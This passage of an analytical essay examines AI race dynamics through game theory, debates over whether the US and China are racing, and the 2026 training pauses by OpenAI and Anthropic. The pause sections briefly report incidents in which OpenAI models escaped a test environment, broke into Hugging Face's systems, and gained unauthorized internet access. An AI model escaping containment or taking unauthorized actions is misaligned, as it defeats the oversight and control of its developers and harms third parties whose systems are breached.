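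If careful development is safe, having that option makes cooperation easier. Suppose the RAND model uses Papenhausen's payoffs, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating an accelerating one. The game then becomes a stag hunt once the risk reaches about 5%, instead of 10%. Accelerating is less tempting because it raises a country's chance of winning only from 50% to 75%, while building alone in Papenhausen's game raises it from zero to 100%.

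The result is different if careful development is nearly as dangerous as racing, with a risk of, say, 15% at the normal pace and 17% at the accelerated one. A country that accelerates alone gains about 0.4*W* and loses only 0.18*W* from the added risk, so the choice of pace is a prisoner's dilemma. But at a 17% risk, the choice between building and stopping altogether is a stag hunt. With the same beliefs, the two governments would need penalties to keep each other to the slower pace, but could maintain a joint halt if they trusted each other enough.

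In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give states the option of a moratorium and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their formulas, though, someone still wins safely after both states pause, and a state that pauses alone can still win. Their pause is therefore closer to careful development than to a permanent halt.

The formulas give three outcomes for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, when there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each does better to pause even if the other races.

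In an uneven contest, it can also be in the leader's interest to pause even though the laggard will still race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%.

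The sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose would add another move to the game. It partly answers both Ash's objection and Aschenbrenner's breakout objection, and it makes building alone less attractive even to a government that thinks it could keep control of its AI.

### What other critics add

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that rivals would then see a superintelligence project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. An AI that could defeat a superpower would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, whoever controlled it would gain enormous power over their own country. Papenhausen's *D* leaves out the losses from war and from a coup at home,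 and adding them would lower the threshold.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The payoffs in their table support this if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. But in another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own AI and a 20% chance that China will build if it does not. It considers losing control and China building equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The quality of verification needed therefore depends heavily on how much worse a race is than mutual restraint.

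Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much a country would gain by winning the race. A leader may not be able to dominate its rivals, because they could steal its models or sabotage its data centers. A very rapid advance might give a country a bigger lead, but would also make it more likely to lose control of its AI. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, a lone racer gets 4 and mutual restraint gives each side 3. They reduce the lone racer's payoff to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

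That table gives their argument too little support. Racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger argument is that the rival's choice is not fixed. If one state races, its rival is more likely to believe that it must race too, while diplomacy or deterrence could make the rival less likely to race.

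Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest to do. She questioned the arms-race analogy in a 2023 essay for TIME. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities competing to pull wooden horses through their gates. Each city wants its horse inside first, but nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities pull hard is no evidence that pulling is wise.

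If Grace is right, the racers may be making a mistake that better information could correct. This challenges Hendrycks's view that convincing companies and governments of the danger may not slow them down. In Papenhausen's model, someone who raises their estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% goes from wanting to build alone to being willing to pause. They still need to trust the other side, so persuasion would have to reach both sides.

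### Is it a race at all?

People use the word "race" for several contests. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) distinguish near-term races, particularly for military applications, from long-term races to AGI or superintelligence. They point out that a race can be harmless, or even bring benefits sooner, but becomes dangerous when the speed that benefits developers harms everyone's interest in safety.

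The word "race" fits companies fairly well. As Abraham and colleagues note, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. It is less clear that governments are racing. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that they were not, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. A country that expected the first AGI to decide the balance of power would probably not give away its best models.

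American politicians and executives, however, often talk as if the race were under way. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump declared in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called for actions to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

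Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous, because it makes cooperation harder and may help start such a race. The warning matters most if the game is a stag hunt, because a country would then race if it believed, even falsely, that the other side was racing.

### What China appears to want

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and resources supported the idea that it was racing to AGI. Abraham and colleagues point to signs that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Papenhausen notes that Xi Jinping has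 given a speech mentioning the risk of losing control of AI, but doubts that outsiders can tell how much this means.

These judgments are not fully independent, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the 2026 article with a third author. Public evidence could also miss a secret program. At least some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. In October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to a call for a ban on superintelligence by pointing to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Its chief executive, Roussel and colleagues recount, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. Pethokoukis argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. One company's plan does not show what the government wants, but a government could quickly adopt such a plan if it came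 to see superintelligence as decisive.

The best reply to those who deny that there is a race is that if American developers stopped, Chinese developers could eventually pass them without ever having set out to build superintelligence first. A country that mainly wants to use AI widely still needs good models, and its companies will keep improving them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear that a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind would therefore apply even to a rival that was not trying to win.

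This reply is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone. It is a weaker argument against a short slowdown, because a rival that is not racing would take longer to catch up. It gives no reason to reject a halt that China joins, and China would give up less by agreeing to such a halt if it is mostly pursuing wider use of AI.

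## What happened when AI developers slowed down on their own

A pause by one company could fail in several ways, and each needs different evidence to establish. The company might lose its position, its rivals might carry on, or others might build what it put off, leaving the race as dangerous as before.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The cautious company loses its position | Customers, staff or investors leave, and it is still behind after it resumes | It keeps its place or soon regains it |
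| Rivals do not follow | They continue at the same pace or speed up | They take costly steps that they would not have taken otherwise |
| Total risk does not fall | Dangerous capabilities arrive at about the same time, with no better safeguards | They arrive later, or with better safeguards across the industry |

Hendrycks's argument depends most on companies losing their competitive position when they slow down, because fear of this keeps them racing. If a worried company would lose little by pausing, it could pause even if no other company did.

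### The chatbot releases

Google and Anthropic fit Hendrycks's example of companies that held back chatbots and then rushed to release them. Google announced its LaMDA language model in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and kept it back for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Ten weeks later, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023, the same month Anthropic released Claude. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google employees had called Bard a "pathological liar" and said the company was neglecting ethics in its hurry.

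Other details fit the collective action account less well. Google's caution was partly commercial, because wrong answers could damage its search engine's reputation. Releasing early also did not guarantee success. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew the demo after three days of criticism. Anthropic did not publicize its decision at the time, so rivals had no example to follow.

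The delay did Anthropic no lasting harm. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at more than $11.5 billion and OpenAI's at $6.7 billion. But Anthropic had held Claude back for less than a year, and a longer wait might have hurt it much more.

### Nixon's decision and rivals' best responses

Elsewhere in the textbook, Hendrycks is more hopeful about acting alone. He writes that unilateral commitments do not bind others but "can change others' best responses to a situation", and gives the example of Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons program.

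Whether one developer's commitment to slow down leads a rival to slow down too depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival does best to keep racing either way. In a stag hunt, the rival does best to slow down if it can see and believe the other's restraint. In a game of chicken, restraint encourages the rival to race, because racing is its best response to a developer it expects to give way.

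After Nixon's decision, the United States kept its position and influenced other countries, but it failed to restrain its main rival, the Soviet Union, which ran a secret program. The decision also gave up little, since the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Hendrycks notes that there are few convincing examples of major powers limiting a technology for which they had no military substitute. An AI company has no comparable substitute if it stops developing better models.

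### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice within two months. On August 7, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model through trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

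In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons, the evidence about Astra and an incident in July in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Liu reports that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The pause did not visibly hurt OpenAI's next release. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The pause may have hurt later releases, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it would affect them.

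OpenAI paused for a second time from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools, but not ChatGPT. OpenAI also decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one, the newspaper Beijing Business Today reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

During this pause, on September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

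### Did rivals follow?

On September 12, between the two pauses, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed with the idea two days earlier.

Agreeing in public takes little effort, and steps that divert staff or delay work are harder to trace to a rival's example. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training, but Beijing Business Today describes this as a response to Anthropic's own incidents in July and August. OpenAI's pauses also followed its own incidents. If two companies find similar faults in similar models, both may slow down without either influencing the other.

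Access for outside evaluators is a clearer case of one company following another. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, and in October it announced that it had given this access to staff of the nonprofit METR. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. Amodei (2026) calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

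That is Amodei's own account, and the method suits practices that slow a company down only a little. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also has to stay near the front for its example to influence others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that this pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as better standards.

Coordinating openly is legally risky. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to act separately even when they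 would prefer a pact.

The companies that paused do not think pausing alone is enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls for "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures that shift incentives. Hendrycks proposes a similar remedy.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

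The essay calls six weeks "very substantial" because the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but investors would probably have reacted differently if they had expected Anthropic to lose its place because of the delay. Anthropic also has some room to slow down, since METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

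OpenAI responded on the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the two also proposed shared safety standards. Such standards could slow every developer, but proposing them is a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than a delay of its own would be.

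### How much time does the delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model of AI development to estimate the effect of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delays a training run but continues its other research, so it can keep improving its methods.

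Rivals matter more when a company stops altogether. If its nearest rival is three months behind and continues at the same speed, stopping delays AI progress by at most three months. The estimated delay of two or three days is far below that limit, probably more because research continued than because of competition. If rivals sped up in response, there might be no delay at all.

Amodei also promised a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. He suggests that a law could require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a stricter measure, a cap on the share of computing power that companies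 may use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | Larsen and Dean |

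The waiting periods apply repeatedly, so a 14-day wait achieves more than a single six-week delay. Even so, the 60-day wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than the American lead over China, so he expects it to require an international agreement.

A slowdown by the leading developers can still slow those behind them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones and may steal American companies' algorithms. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy.

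Total risk also depends on who builds the first dangerous system. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is first and a 60% chance if a rival is. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, and a delay cuts that to 40%. The delay then reduces total risk only if it raises the chance of a good outcome when Anthropic is first from 80% to above 85%. A smaller improvement is enough if rivals also adopt the safety methods Anthropic develops during the delay.

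### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Both companies have also written policies that tie their own caution to what others do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards for its most dangerous models, to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

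The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a danger threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone whenever safeguards fell behind, arguing that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

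These reasons concern total risk, not lost revenue, and they are strongest for misuse. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little risk. The reasons are weaker for loss of control, because each dangerous system can fail separately. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 19%, and removing one system reduces it to 10%.

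The clauses show that developers take Hendrycks's argument seriously, but they let a company that profits from looser safeguards decide when competition justifies loosening them. OpenAI's conditions limit this discretion by requiring a public explanation. Despite the clauses, both companies slowed down in 2026 without waiting for rivals to do so.

### Races with human players

Simulations can put people in situations that companies have not yet faced. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* held over four years. Participants play governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide how their choices turn out.

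The facilitators found that races were destabilizing and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. This fits Hendrycks's view that restraint needs the support of institutions. But the designers decided how dangerous racing would be, so the bad outcomes partly reflect the games' rules. The games also had no comparison group in which, for example, one randomly chosen player had to pause.

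### Limits of the evidence

The real pauses are few and short. OpenAI's lasted two weeks and 11 days, apart from the larger run it kept on hold, and Anthropic's delay is ongoing. Both companies were near the front and had plenty of customers, so their experience is weak evidence about a company that is struggling to keep up. Nobody can observe how the same months would have gone without the pauses, and OpenAI might have had to stop for repairs even without rivals.

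Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company that pauses is giving up progress it could have made. Some of the critics Liu quotes suspected that "safety" could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Such records would show whether a company that announced a pause had shifted computing power away from making its models more capable.
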